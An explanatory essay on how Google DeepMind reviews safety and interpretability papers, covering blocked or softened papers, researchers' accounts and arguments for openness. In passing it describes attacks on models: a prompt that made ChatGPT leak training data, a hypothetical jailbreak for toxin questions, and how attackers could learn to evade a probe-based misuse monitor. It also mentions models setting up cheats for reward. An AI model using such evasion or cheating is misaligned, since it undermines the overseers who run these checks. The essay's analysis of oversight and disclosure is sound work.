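# Publishing AI safety and interpretability research at Google DeepMind

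## Google DeepMind's safety teams and the review of their papers

Google DeepMind is the part of Google that builds Gemini, its family of commercial AI models. It also employs one of the larger groups of researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its employees need internal approval before releasing a paper. This publication review became stricter after 2023, and Google has not published its rules. Academics, rival laboratories and governments use this safety research, so it matters to them whether the stricter review held some of it back, and whether safety papers were easier or harder to get approved than papers on making models more capable.

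Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. In an April 2024 note to staff, *Building for our AI future*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited the merger with speeding up Gemini. He also moved Google's remaining model-building teams and some of its Responsible AI teams into the merged laboratory. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the laboratory has since organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, and that some researchers feel this has displaced open-ended science. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu,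 until then chief technology officer, took over. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis's announcement to staff, says that he oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, so he is responsible for both the product and research that might expose its faults. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he told employees that his primary focus is the Gemini roadmap.

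### Four groups that outsiders often lump together

DeepMind has had a team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) since 2016, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (Shah, 2025). Its present form is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), led by Rohin Shah. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes ASAT as the main group at the company working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Much of its research concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. For example, members study whether a person can catch a model's bad intentions by reading its written reasoning, and whether two models arguing against each other can help a weaker judge reach the truth. The rest of the company deals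 mainly with more immediate and less severe harms, according to *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026).

ASAT is small by Google's standards. In August 2024 its leaders said it had between 30 and 50 people, depending on where one drew the boundary. That count excluded people working on present-day safety or on resistance to attacks. The leaders said the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and, as of August 2024, by 37% so far that year. The team's hiring posts from February 2025 and July 2026 do not give a headcount. Shah wrote in the 2025 post that Anthropic, the rival laboratory that develops the Claude models, probably had a substantially larger safety team. In Wiblin and Shah's *Rohin Shah on AGI safety* (2026), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that his team was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI.

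The interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, is part of ASAT and studies what happens inside a model when it produces an output. The team does some of this work on Gemma, Google's smaller models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. A paper about Gemma need not reveal anything about Gemini. But the team has also helped to build defences against misuse for Gemini itself, and that work is harder to describe without revealing details of the model.

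Frontier Safety, the work around Google's Frontier Safety Framework, involves more teams than ASAT. The framework is a published set of rules that link levels of dangerous capability to security and deployment measures. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar write, this work involved "a huge number of teams across Google". ASAT had done much of it itself two years earlier. Partner teams produced the tests for harmful manipulation and cyberattacks, for example. A paper on a dangerous-capability test may therefore have few or no ASAT authors, and the managers behind it may work elsewhere in the company.

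Security and privacy researchers are another separate group. They study how an outsider could attack a model, for example by extracting text from its training data or by getting instructions past its safeguards. ASAT works with Google's security engineers to monitor the AI agents that Google uses internally, but Shah told Wiblin that engineers on the security team do not belong to ASAT. Security researchers and alignment theorists write different kinds of papers, so one group's complaints about review may not apply to the other's work.

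Another group, Gemini Safety, trains the current Gemini models to behave safely. A responsibility team of about 90 people moved to Google's global affairs division in 2026, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. None of the safety groups has the final say over Gemini. Shah called ASAT's role advisory. If he objects to a model launch, he takes the matter to his manager, Anca Dragan, who once headed safety and now co-leads Gemini's post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. Shah was talking about launches, not papers, but this arrangement means that the first senior person above ASAT also has a product to deliver.

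### Why a company reviews papers at all

Publishing helps an AI company attract researchers, who want credit for their work, and set norms that others follow. Nolan cites figures from Zeki Data, which tracks technical hiring. DeepMind's share of the research and senior engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% by 2025–26. Zeki's founder observed that DeepMind's weakening hold on talent coincided with tighter publication rules. This is weak evidence that the rules caused the decline, since current and former staff also blamed rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had yet to go public.

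A reviewer has to weigh the gains from publishing against five risks: loss of trade secrets, damage to reputation, legal problems, harm to users of a flawed system, and harm from the information itself. A hypothetical example helps show how these risks differ. A team at Google DeepMind finds an unusual style of prompt that gets Gemini to answer 30 of 100 test questions about making a toxin, all of which it would normally refuse. The same prompts work on two rivals' models. The team then trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and the probe detects 27 of the 30 cases. This section calls the write-up the toxin paper and compares it with a capability paper on a cheaper way to train Gemini.

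Trade secrets weigh less on the toxin paper. Take the training method out of the capability paper and nothing remains, whereas the toxin paper needs only a few commercial details, such as which layer of Gemini the probe reads and what it costs to run. The authors could omit these, or repeat the experiment on Gemma. An embargo, meaning a fixed delay between a paper being ready and its release, suits the capability paper well, because a rival who learns of a method six months late has lost six months. (Six months is the embargo that the Financial Times reported in 2025 for some generative-AI papers at Google DeepMind.)

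The difference between the two kinds of paper has probably narrowed, though. Shah and Farquhar say that ASAT now focuses more on getting its methods into production, and that some of its members work closely with the Gemini teams. A paper on how training gives Gemini its safety properties also describes part of how Google trains Gemini. Some safety methods might also improve performance. ASAT's MONA training method rewards each step of a task according to an overseer's forecast of where the step will lead, rather than the final result, so a model gains nothing by setting up a cheat several steps ahead. Shah guessed, in conversation with Wiblin, that at current capability levels this kind of feedback would also make models more capable, but he stressed that the MONA paper had not tested the idea.

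The reputational risk, by contrast, is greater for safety papers than for capability papers. A capability paper is almost an advertisement. The toxin paper would let a journalist write "Gemini explained how to make a toxin 30 times out of 100", and careful editing cannot remove the embarrassment because the finding itself is embarrassing. Not publishing can also harm the company's reputation. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), British lawmakers accused the company in August 2025 of "a troubling breach of trust" over its safety reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They complained that it had published too little and too late.

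A related concern is the legal exposure that a written record creates. Once the toxin paper is out, a court or regulator has dated proof that Google knew of the flaw, and a sentence about a planned fix can look like a promise. Shah told Wiblin that Google is "very paranoid" about commitments and anything it says it is doing. He meant this as a compliment, since it makes the company's statements easier to trust, but such caution will slow the review of a safety paper. Capability papers also carry legal risks, mainly where they describe training data that belongs to someone else. The legal burden is likely to be heavier for a safety paper about a live product than for a capability paper, and close to nothing for alignment theory.

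Responsible disclosure means telling a system's owner about a flaw privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing the flaw. It rarely affects capability papers, but for the toxin paper it means warning two rivals and waiting for Google's own engineers to make a fix. The length of the wait depends on where the fix is made. Shah told Wiblin that Gemini is a single set of weights that must satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and that a change that helps with one can unexpectedly make others worse. Filters outside the model are much quicker to update. Outsiders can later check the purpose of this kind of delay, unlike that of an embargo, by testing whether the prompts still work.

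The remaining risk is an information hazard, which is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. In the toxin paper, the hazardous information is in the test questions, the prompts and Gemini's answers. Shah said that much of the detail in Google's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is hazardous in this sense, and that many outside evaluators probably have weaker information security than Google. A reviewer can usually deal with the problem by cutting the hazardous details. The toxin paper could still include the count of 30 out of 100 and the design of the probe. Papers about dangerous capabilities carry more of this risk than ordinary capability papers, unless one believes that any advance in AI methods feeds a dangerous race between companies. On that view, the cheaper training method is the greater hazard. Shah told Wiblin that this view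 is common and that he was fairly uncertain about it.

Of the five considerations, only trade secrecy clearly favours the safety paper. The other four can all count against it when it concerns a live product. A reviewer who applies the same standard to every paper might approve a theorem about debate in a week and hold the toxin paper for months, without having any policy on safety research. The final text can hint at the motive. Concern about trade secrets tends to lead to vague descriptions of the model or a switch to Gemma, and concern about information hazards to missing test questions. If Gemini's failures are missing but rival models' failures remain, reputation is the likelier explanation.

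### What would count as exemption or special scrutiny

Testing whether Google DeepMind exempts safety research from parts of its review, or gives it special scrutiny, requires comparing safety and capability papers that differ only in subject. Safety research is exempt if a safety paper can skip a step, such as an extra approval or the embargo, that a capability paper with the same amount of commercially sensitive detail would have to pass. It receives special scrutiny if a safety paper needs more approvals, waits longer or loses more of its content than such a capability paper because of what it says about safety. Time spent fixing a flaw and the removal of hazardous test questions do not count as special scrutiny if the company would require the same of any paper with that content. If safety papers are exempt from the embargo, those that would otherwise fall under it should typically have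 shorter waits than capability papers with the same amount of sensitive detail. If special scrutiny takes the form of delay, safety papers should typically have longer waits.

Holding *d* constant is essential. For example, review might take six months for any paper with details of Gemini and one month for any other. If 80 of 100 capability papers but only 20 of 100 safety papers contained such details, the average wait would be (80 × 6 + 20 × 1) / 100 = 5 months for capability papers and (20 × 6 + 80 × 1) / 100 = 2 months for safety papers. Safety papers would come out three months sooner on average, even though the rule doesn't distinguish between safety and capability research. A company could also combine exemption with special scrutiny by waiving the embargo for safety work but still sending every paper that criticises Gemini to its communications staff.

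No one outside Google has the records needed for such a comparison, so the evidence is indirect. Journalists with anonymous sources can reveal a rule or a disputed case, but they can rarely establish how common it is. Researchers who speak under their own names put their credibility behind their accounts, though current staff depend on the company and former staff may have left over what they describe. Contracts give the exact wording of restrictions on what employees may say, but they do not show how often Google enforces them. Google DeepMind staff were contesting some of that wording in November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

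Published papers and software tools are the easiest evidence to check, because they have dates, authors and contents, but they show only the work that passed review. The reports that Google issues with each Gemini model show how much it will disclose about a product at launch, when disclosure can do the company the most harm. The team itself is often the best public source on work that has not appeared. Shah and Farquhar state, for example, that most of their team's effort on overseeing stronger models goes into experiments on debate that it has not yet published. Work can also go unpublished without being blocked. Shah told Wiblin that a test can be good enough to inform a launch decision long before it is stable enough for a paper. Conversely, researchers who expect a refusal may never write the paper, which would leave no record of the lost work even in Google's own files.

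Paper counts do not show how much safety research goes unpublished. Shah estimated in his 2025 post that Google DeepMind and Anthropic produced similar numbers of AGI safety papers over 2023 and 2024, and that OpenAI produced fewer. He called this a very dumb baseline and noted that a fair comparison would need to include work that never became public. For a team of a few dozen people, losing two or three important papers a year would be serious, but the loss would be almost impossible to distinguish from normal variation in the total.

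## Press reports of blocked and delayed papers

The best-documented case of Google stopping a critical paper happened in 2020 outside DeepMind, which then ran separately from Google's other research groups. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person AI ethics team at Google. With colleagues inside and outside the company, they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a survey of the risks of large language models, the kind of system Google later built Gemini on. Managers ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper, and she lost her job within weeks.

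### The 2020 dispute and the "sensitive topics" review

The draft surveyed other people's published work, so trade secrecy cannot explain the order. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four risks raised in the draft. Large models use a lot of energy and money. Their training text is too large for anyone to check for racist or sexist material. They draw research effort away from other approaches, and their fluent output makes it easy to fool people.

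Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave staff two reasons in an email that Platformer published with Gebru's own in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that they had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but nobody would tell her who had written them. When she made learning those names a condition of staying, Google treated her message as a resignation, but she says Google fired her.

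Neither of Dean's reasons fits well with how Google seems to have handled other papers. Employee organisers published internal data, reported by Vice, in which most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it. Staff evidently often broke the two-week rule, though the data do not show whether Google ever withdrew another late paper. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review, though he could speak only for his own papers. Even if Dean was right that the paper left out relevant research, the authors could have added citations. The draft already had 128 references, and Emily Bender, a co-author at the University of Washington, said she was open to including more.

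*Stochastic Parrots* reached readers despite the order. Bender, a coauthor from outside Google, gave the draft to MIT Technology Review. A paper written entirely by Google employees would have had no outside coauthor to share it. The paper was presented at an academic conference in 2021, according to the University of Washington's page on it. Mitchell, who said the company had ordered her name removed, was listed in one online version as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

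Later in December 2020, the Reuters journalists Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin reported that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review that year (*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’*, Insurance Journal, 2020). Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on any of dozens of subjects, including bias in Google's own services, China, the oil industry and systems that recommend content. Eight current and former employees said that this was in addition to the standard review, which already checked for trade secrets. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the new review.

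Reuters found three papers that authors had softened at reviewers' request. One was about aligning recommender systems, such as YouTube's, with human values. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide the real challenges. They had raised concerns in the draft about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. In the published version they wrote instead that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they removed every reference to Google's products. In another paper, according to one source, the authors toned down a remark about mistakes by Google Translate.

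The remaining paper, "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", showed that a model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material. Approval took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, later described the lawyers' edits in a message to hundreds of colleagues, which Reuters obtained and BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports. The lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required the authors to delete the words "breach" and "sensitive", references to Google technology, and the finding that the model leaked copyrighted content. Google replied that it had no objection to the topic and had corrected legal terms that the authors had used inaccurately. This reasonably explains the removal of "breach", which has a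 legal meaning, but not the replacement of "concerns".

These cases meet the test for special scrutiny fairly well. Google listed certain critical topics in advance and required an extra round of review for papers on them, and the edits made the findings sound milder. Google did not defend the arrangement for long. At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean said the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Managers promised a questionnaire to sort projects by risk and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) reports that the company changed the review to make it more consistent and transparent. Outsiders still cannot read the rules, so any gain in transparency was for employees.

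### What the Financial Times reported in 2025

The Financial Times reported on Google DeepMind's review on 1 April 2025, two years after the merger with Google Brain. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the newspaper, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), mentions a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before release. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers, as Márquez also reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. These papers were about generative AI, the technology behind Gemini and ChatGPT.

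A six-month embargo can leave a finding about a product out of date by the time it is published. If researchers had finished comparing the first Gemini models with OpenAI's GPT-4 in January 2024, they could not have released the comparison until July. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o as its main model, and Google had moved on to Gemini 1.5. The method might still have been useful to other researchers, but any warning to users would have come too late. It is unclear from the accounts of the article whether a safety paper about Gemini counted as strategic.

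The need for several approvals may be the greater obstacle for a contentious paper, because much safety research can get stuck even if no reviewer strongly opposes it. If four people must agree and each independently approves 90% of ordinary papers, about 66% get through (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each approves 70% of papers that criticise a product, only about 24% do. These figures are only an illustration, since real reviewers talk to each other and can ask for changes instead of refusing.

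Three former scientists told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind was most reluctant to publish papers that would give competitors useful innovations or make Gemini look bad beside other companies' models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* and Nolan describe the same two categories. Reluctance to give away innovations would mostly affect capability research, but reluctance to publish unfavourable comparisons could also affect safety research, since comparing models is an ordinary way to test whether a product is safe.

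Most of the outside criticism at the time concerned capability research. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine Google DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily under the new rules. Her view may be too pessimistic, because the reported embargo was for generative AI and AlphaFold is a tool for biologists. The embargo as described fits safety papers about Gemini much better.

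### The Gemini paper and the ChatGPT paper

The Financial Times also reported that Google DeepMind had blocked two papers. In one, researchers had found Gemini to be less capable or less safe than rival models, especially GPT-4. In the other, researchers had found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. The newspaper attributed both accounts to one current employee and gave no titles, authors or dates.

The Gemini paper was safety research if it found Gemini "less safe" than GPT-4, for example because Gemini more often helped users with dangerous requests. That would have been a safety finding about a product already in public use. If it found Gemini only "less capable", for example at mathematics, it was an embarrassing capability paper. Sherwood News' summary, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, mentions only weaker performance, so its readers would have no reason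 to think that safety was involved. Either way, the objection can hardly have been to comparisons as such, because Google published benchmark results that put its largest model ahead of GPT-4 when it launched Gemini in December 2023.

The ChatGPT paper is the clearer safety finding, although it concerned another company's product. It described a vulnerability, a way to make a system do what its makers tried to prevent, and that matters to the system's users whoever finds it. According to ITdaily, DeepMind worried that publishing such work would look "hostile". This worry is unrelated to trade secrets, and it does not fit a simple wish to protect Gemini, since a paper about ChatGPT's flaws would, if anything, have made Gemini look better.

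A rule against seeming hostile to competitors would mainly restrict safety work, even if it never mentioned safety. Announcing that Gemini outscores ChatGPT looks like normal competition, but when Google staff announce that ChatGPT leaks private data, it looks like an attack. If reviewers refused the paper for that reason, they gave it special scrutiny, because they were objecting to the flaw it reported. Their caution has some merit, since companies might stop warning each other in private if every laboratory published its rivals' flaws for advantage. That risk is a reason to have a fair procedure and a deadline, rather than to refuse publication. A private warning helps OpenAI repair ChatGPT, but people who build other models learn about the weakness only if somebody publishes it.

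According to the Financial Times, Google DeepMind said that it does not block papers about security vulnerabilities and publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy. At least one well-known paper supports this. In November 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it output pieces of its training data. 404 Media reported that in one case the output included a real person's email address and phone number. The paper was very awkward for OpenAI, and Google DeepMind let its employees put their names to it.

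So there was no blanket ban on exposing ChatGPT's flaws in late 2023. Reviewers may have become stricter afterwards, or they may have made an exception in the case the employee described. The researchers may also have mistaken a long disclosure delay for a refusal, or reviewers may have had scientific objections that the employee did not know about or did not accept. Responsible disclosure can explain a delay of some months, but not a permanent refusal because the paper would seem hostile.

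The company also told the newspaper, in more general terms, that it had always been committed to research and was updating its policies in ways that would preserve its teams' ability to publish. Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, a summary of the article on a personal blog, adds that the process gives authors early clarity about what they can publish and that the company still releases hundreds of papers a year.

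An early refusal at least lets a researcher work on something else. Gebru, by contrast, had warned the policy staff before she began writing, waited two months for a substantive reply, and then received an order to withdraw a finished paper. But an early refusal also leaves less evidence. There is no draft to compare with the published version, as there was for the recommender paper, and perhaps nothing that anyone would describe as a blocked paper.

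The number of papers published is a weaker defence. Suppose the company publishes 300 papers in a year, and its staff write another ten that are critical of Gemini. Blocking two of those ten would reduce the total by less than 1% but remove a fifth of the critical work. Google made much the same defence in 2020, the year reviewers had the three papers softened, when Dean said that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year.

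### How well the 2025 account holds up

The review almost certainly became stricter, since seven people described the change and the company acknowledged that it was revising its policies. Three former scientists described the two areas of greatest reluctance, which is good support, though they may not have known the latest rules. Only one person described the blocked papers. That person was a current employee who had recent knowledge and could have lost their job, and they described one case that embarrassed Google and another that would have embarrassed OpenAI. Someone who simply wanted to accuse Google of hiding Gemini's faults would have had little reason to mention the ChatGPT paper. This makes the account more believable, but it still comes from a single source.

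Some retellings make the evidence look broader than it was. Sherwood News attributes the withheld work to "researchers", and ITdaily uses the plural for blocked publications about other companies' systems. These summaries all draw on the same article, but someone who read a few of them could easily conclude that several witnesses had independently described a regular practice.

Anonymity is understandable here, since Google could dismiss a current employee for talking to a journalist, but it limits what readers can check. In December 2020 Reuters gave the title of the recommender paper and quoted from a draft, and Mitchell criticised the review under her own name. Anyone could compare the paper's final wording with what Reuters reported of the draft. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for the Gemini and ChatGPT papers. They also cannot judge the quality of the research, check whether it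 came out later under another title, or tell whether its authors belonged to the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, a security group or neither.

No one quoted in the accounts of the article says that the company exempted its safety teams from the stricter review or examined their work more closely. The complaints were about careers, competition and the priority given to products. One former researcher called being unable to publish a career killer, which applies as much to people working on image generation as to people working on alignment. In the same week, Google DeepMind released a 145-page paper on AGI safety, which Fortune (2025) covered, so the stricter review evidently did not stop safety research as a whole. But a general paper on how to make future systems safe is easy for a company to approve, and its release does not show whether the review would allow the kind of finding that the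 employee said had been refused.

The month before the article appeared, Carlini, the co-author who had objected to the lawyers' edits, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind, partly because he disagreed with its leadership over publication. Later reporting has supported the general picture but added nothing about the two cases. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described AI companies in general as withholding research they might once have shared. Nolan's article of August 2026 mentions the embargo and the company's reply again but gives no new example of a blocked paper. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) covered a separate issue, the contract terms that limit what London employees may say in public. Nobody appears to have publicly identified the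 Gemini paper or the ChatGPT paper, and the employee's account of them remains uncorroborated.

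## What named researchers say about getting safety work approved

Nicholas Carlini made the most direct signed complaint about Google DeepMind's publication review. He had earlier told colleagues how lawyers softened his paper on training data. On 5 March 2025 he announced on his website that he was leaving after seven years to spend a year at Anthropic. The announcement was a much shortened version of a document he had sent to colleagues. Carlini studies adversarial machine learning, or how attackers can make models misbehave or leak data. His complaint concerned security and privacy research, so it is only indirect evidence about alignment theory and interpretability.

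### Carlini's reasons for leaving

Carlini wrote that DeepMind's leaders did not share two of his beliefs about publication. He thinks research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn in limited time and researchers need to learn from one another. He also thinks scientists should write papers for other scientists, without the promotional tone of a press release or the hedging of a legal brief. Because of this disagreement, getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and he felt he could no longer do the work he thought most important.

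Carlini expected readers to object that he seemed to have been publishing without trouble, and answered that he had managed it only by being willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". If so, his publication record makes the review look easier than it was. The November 2023 paper on extracting ChatGPT's training data supports the company's statement that it publishes security flaws. But Carlini co-wrote that paper, and he did not say in his announcement whether he had to force it through. If he did, a less stubborn researcher might have given up on it.

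He also didn't make clear how he forced papers through. He may have argued with reviewers until they gave in, or appealed to someone senior, in which case the process was slow but could still lead to the right decision. If he submitted work without waiting for permission, the rules as written would have stopped it.

Carlini gave his Google colleagues more detail and suggested improvements to the process, but he saw no compelling public interest in publishing his specific complaints. So he named no blocked paper and gave no figures for delays. He wrote that his colleagues and day-to-day managers had supported him in every way possible, and that his disagreement was with DeepMind's leadership. The obstacles he met probably came from above his day-to-day managers.

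His account is evidence against an exemption for security research, since he probably wouldn't have needed to force papers through if they could skip the difficult steps. It doesn't show that such papers get special scrutiny, because he did not compare his experience with that of people writing capability papers. Stricter rules for everyone would explain slower approvals, but would less easily explain the hedging, since reviewers have most reason to ask for it in papers about faults.

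### The researchers who stayed

Shah had answered a similar complaint a few weeks earlier in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*. He thought people in AI safety greatly overstated the worry that the company's bureaucracy stifles all productivity. He wrote that bureaucracy does sometimes try to block things "for silly reasons", but that this doesn't happen often to any one researcher, and that the team escalates important cases to get the right decision. He was writing about bureaucracy in general and did not mention paper review by name. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's alignment team told applicants that his answers mostly still held.

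Shah did concede that bureaucracy causes significant delays. He considered this much less harmful than lost productivity, because researchers can work on other projects while they wait. That is a fair point about output, but the results still come out late. If a researcher finishes a paper every three months and each one waits six months for approval, the researcher still publishes four a year once the first is out, but every result reaches readers six months late. As with the embargo, the delay does the most harm when the result concerns a model that people are using.

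In both Shah's and Carlini's accounts, someone tries to stop a piece of work and a determined researcher gets it through. Shah calls this escalating and Carlini calls it forcing, but they may be describing much the same experience. They disagree about how often it happens and how much of a burden it is. Their fields may explain part of the disagreement, since Carlini looked for weaknesses in real systems and much of Shah's team studies problems that future systems might have. Both men also had unusual influence. Carlini was prominent enough to have several potential funders for a new security nonprofit, and Shah can take a dispute to Dragan. A new employee with an awkward result has neither advantage, and no one in that position seems to have described the process under their own name.

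In the interview he recorded with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Shah said people had called the first Frontier Safety Framework weak because Google never used the word "commit" in it. He thought the cautious wording gave a more accurate picture of what Google would do. Anthropic had used "commit" freely in its own policy and later replaced much of that language with weaker wording. When Wiblin asked which measures from a DeepMind safety plan he was committing to, Shah changed the word to "planning".

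Carlini's complaint about hedged papers and Shah's praise for careful wording may well be about the same habit. Hedging makes sense for promises, because a statement about what Google will do next year can become false when plans change. But softening a report that a model revealed 40 phone numbers only makes it less informative, since the report is already either true or false.

Shah favors more selective openness than Carlini does. He told 80,000 Hours that papers let other researchers build on his team's tests, and that he wanted to keep publishing them "where we can". To hold companies to account, though, he would rather have outside specialists get enough access to study a company in detail and then publish a report, probably with some parts removed. He was wary of a general promise to share information even with them, partly because weapons tests contain hazardous details.

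The team's long paper on AGI safety gives little detail on treating an AI system inside the company as an untrusted insider. Shah said this was mostly because the team's thinking was less developed when it wrote the paper.

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team, told Wiblin in a July 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours that the safety team can decide for itself what to work on, but that getting a technique into a production model is much harder. He explained that in a large organisation, different people are responsible for protecting different things, and a disagreement goes to more and more senior people until someone can settle it. He was talking about large organisations in general, not about paper approval at DeepMind, but his description fits Shah's account of escalation.

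Nanda's team has been open about disappointments in its own research. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why the team had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer models and moved to work it can test on current ones. Lewis Smith and colleagues have posted research notes that they did not think suitable for a paper. None of these disclosures reflects badly on a product, so they are weak evidence about whether the same people could publish an unflattering result about Gemini. That question is more pressing for the subteam advertised in Google DeepMind's *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring for Applied Interpretability*, because its job is to use the internals of production models to make them safer.

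### Bias, and the question of an exemption

Carlini had just accepted a job at a competitor, which gave him a reason to make his old employer look bad and his new one look good. But he wrote several things that someone with a grudge probably would not. He praised his managers, called the interference "mildly annoying", and acknowledged that he was lucky to be able to quit over it. He also wrote that he did not completely trust Anthropic, and admitted that other recruits might not get the assurances it had given him. His general claim agrees with the anonymous complaints about stricter vetting that the Financial Times published a few weeks later, which Berkowitz summarises.

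Shah's 2025 account was part of a recruitment post for a team he leads, though he acknowledged that he would prefer his own team's work because he has so much influence over it. Current employees also have to keep working with the people who approve their papers, and they may need permission to speak in public. Shah told 80,000 Hours that his opinions were his alone, but that does not make him independent of Google. Even honest accounts from current employees could mislead outsiders, because researchers who find the review intolerable may have left.

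Researchers may also keep their views private for reasons other than pressure from an employer. Nanda refuses to give a public estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe because, he told 80,000 Hours, people give too much weight to such numbers from prominent researchers, whose expertise may be in something else.

No named researcher appears to have described a formal exemption for safety papers at Google DeepMind. Shah described escalation as a way to contest a decision, and Nanda described his team's autonomy over what it studies, not what it may release. The closest thing to an exemption in these accounts is at Anthropic, where, as far as Carlini could tell, people publish safety work and keep product work private. But he described a shared attitude and some personal assurances, not a written rule. These accounts do not establish whether reviewers at Google DeepMind have an informal habit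 of approving alignment papers quickly.

### Should safety findings be open by default?

Carlini argued that safety should not be a competitive advantage, because every developer needs to make its models safe, nobody yet knows how, and no single organisation will work it out alone. He wanted companies to treat safety as research and publish it, even if they kept their methods for training better models to themselves. He did not think everyone in security should publish, since a company also needs people who apply known methods to its products.

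Google DeepMind has benefited from research that others published. Shah said the most useful outside research had been the work on AI control by Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Control means designing safeguards that would still work if a model were trying to defeat them, for example by having a weaker but more trusted model check its actions. Shah told 80,000 Hours that, in the medium term, the company would probably use control arguments to make the case that Gemini is safe from misalignment when Google uses it internally. However, Redwood has no commercial model to protect, so it has less to lose by publishing than Google does.

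Publication also helps researchers find their own mistakes. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a paper he had supervised on how tiny neural networks do a mathematical task. A later paper showed that his explanation was partly right but missed important things, and a third found gaps in both. He leans towards believing the third but isn't entirely sure. A company that relied on an unpublished safety method could go a long time without noticing this kind of error.

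Safety is harder to separate from commercial advantage than Carlini's argument suggests. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that safety work which does nothing for capabilities is probably bad safety work, because safety work is meant to make models do what people want, which is commercially useful. Shah, for example, guessed that the MONA training method would also make models more capable. A reviewer could therefore reasonably regard some safety methods as trade secrets. This means companies would give up more by adopting Carlini's policy, but it doesn't refute his argument, which was about what they should do.

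When choosing projects, Nanda asks whether the work advances safety more than it advances general capabilities. A company could use the same test to decide what to publish, though he did not propose it for that purpose. For example, the company might release a method that halves cheating and slightly improves coding, but delay one that slightly reduces cheating and greatly improves coding.

People also object to openness because a safety paper can reveal a model's internals or help people attack it. A paper on a misuse monitor for Gemini would raise both objections. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are cheap enough to run every time someone uses a model. He suggested using one to select the most suspicious 1% of cases for a more expensive monitor, which would cut the cost about a hundredfold. Suppose Google does this with a million requests, of which 200 ask for help with a cyberattack.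 The probe sends 10,000 requests to the second monitor, including 190 of the 200, and misses the other ten.

Other companies would mainly want to know the design, the cost and the 5% miss rate. An attacker couldn't learn from these how to write a request that the probe misses. An attacker might learn that from the ten missed requests, so Google would have good reason to withhold them until it had retrained the probe. The paper could also omit which layer of Gemini the probe reads, since other companies would have to find the best layer in their own models anyway.

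Running the experiment on Gemma instead might help attackers more, because anyone can download Gemma, train a similar probe and practise evading it. The researchers could check before release whether requests that fool the Gemma probe also fool the one on Gemini.

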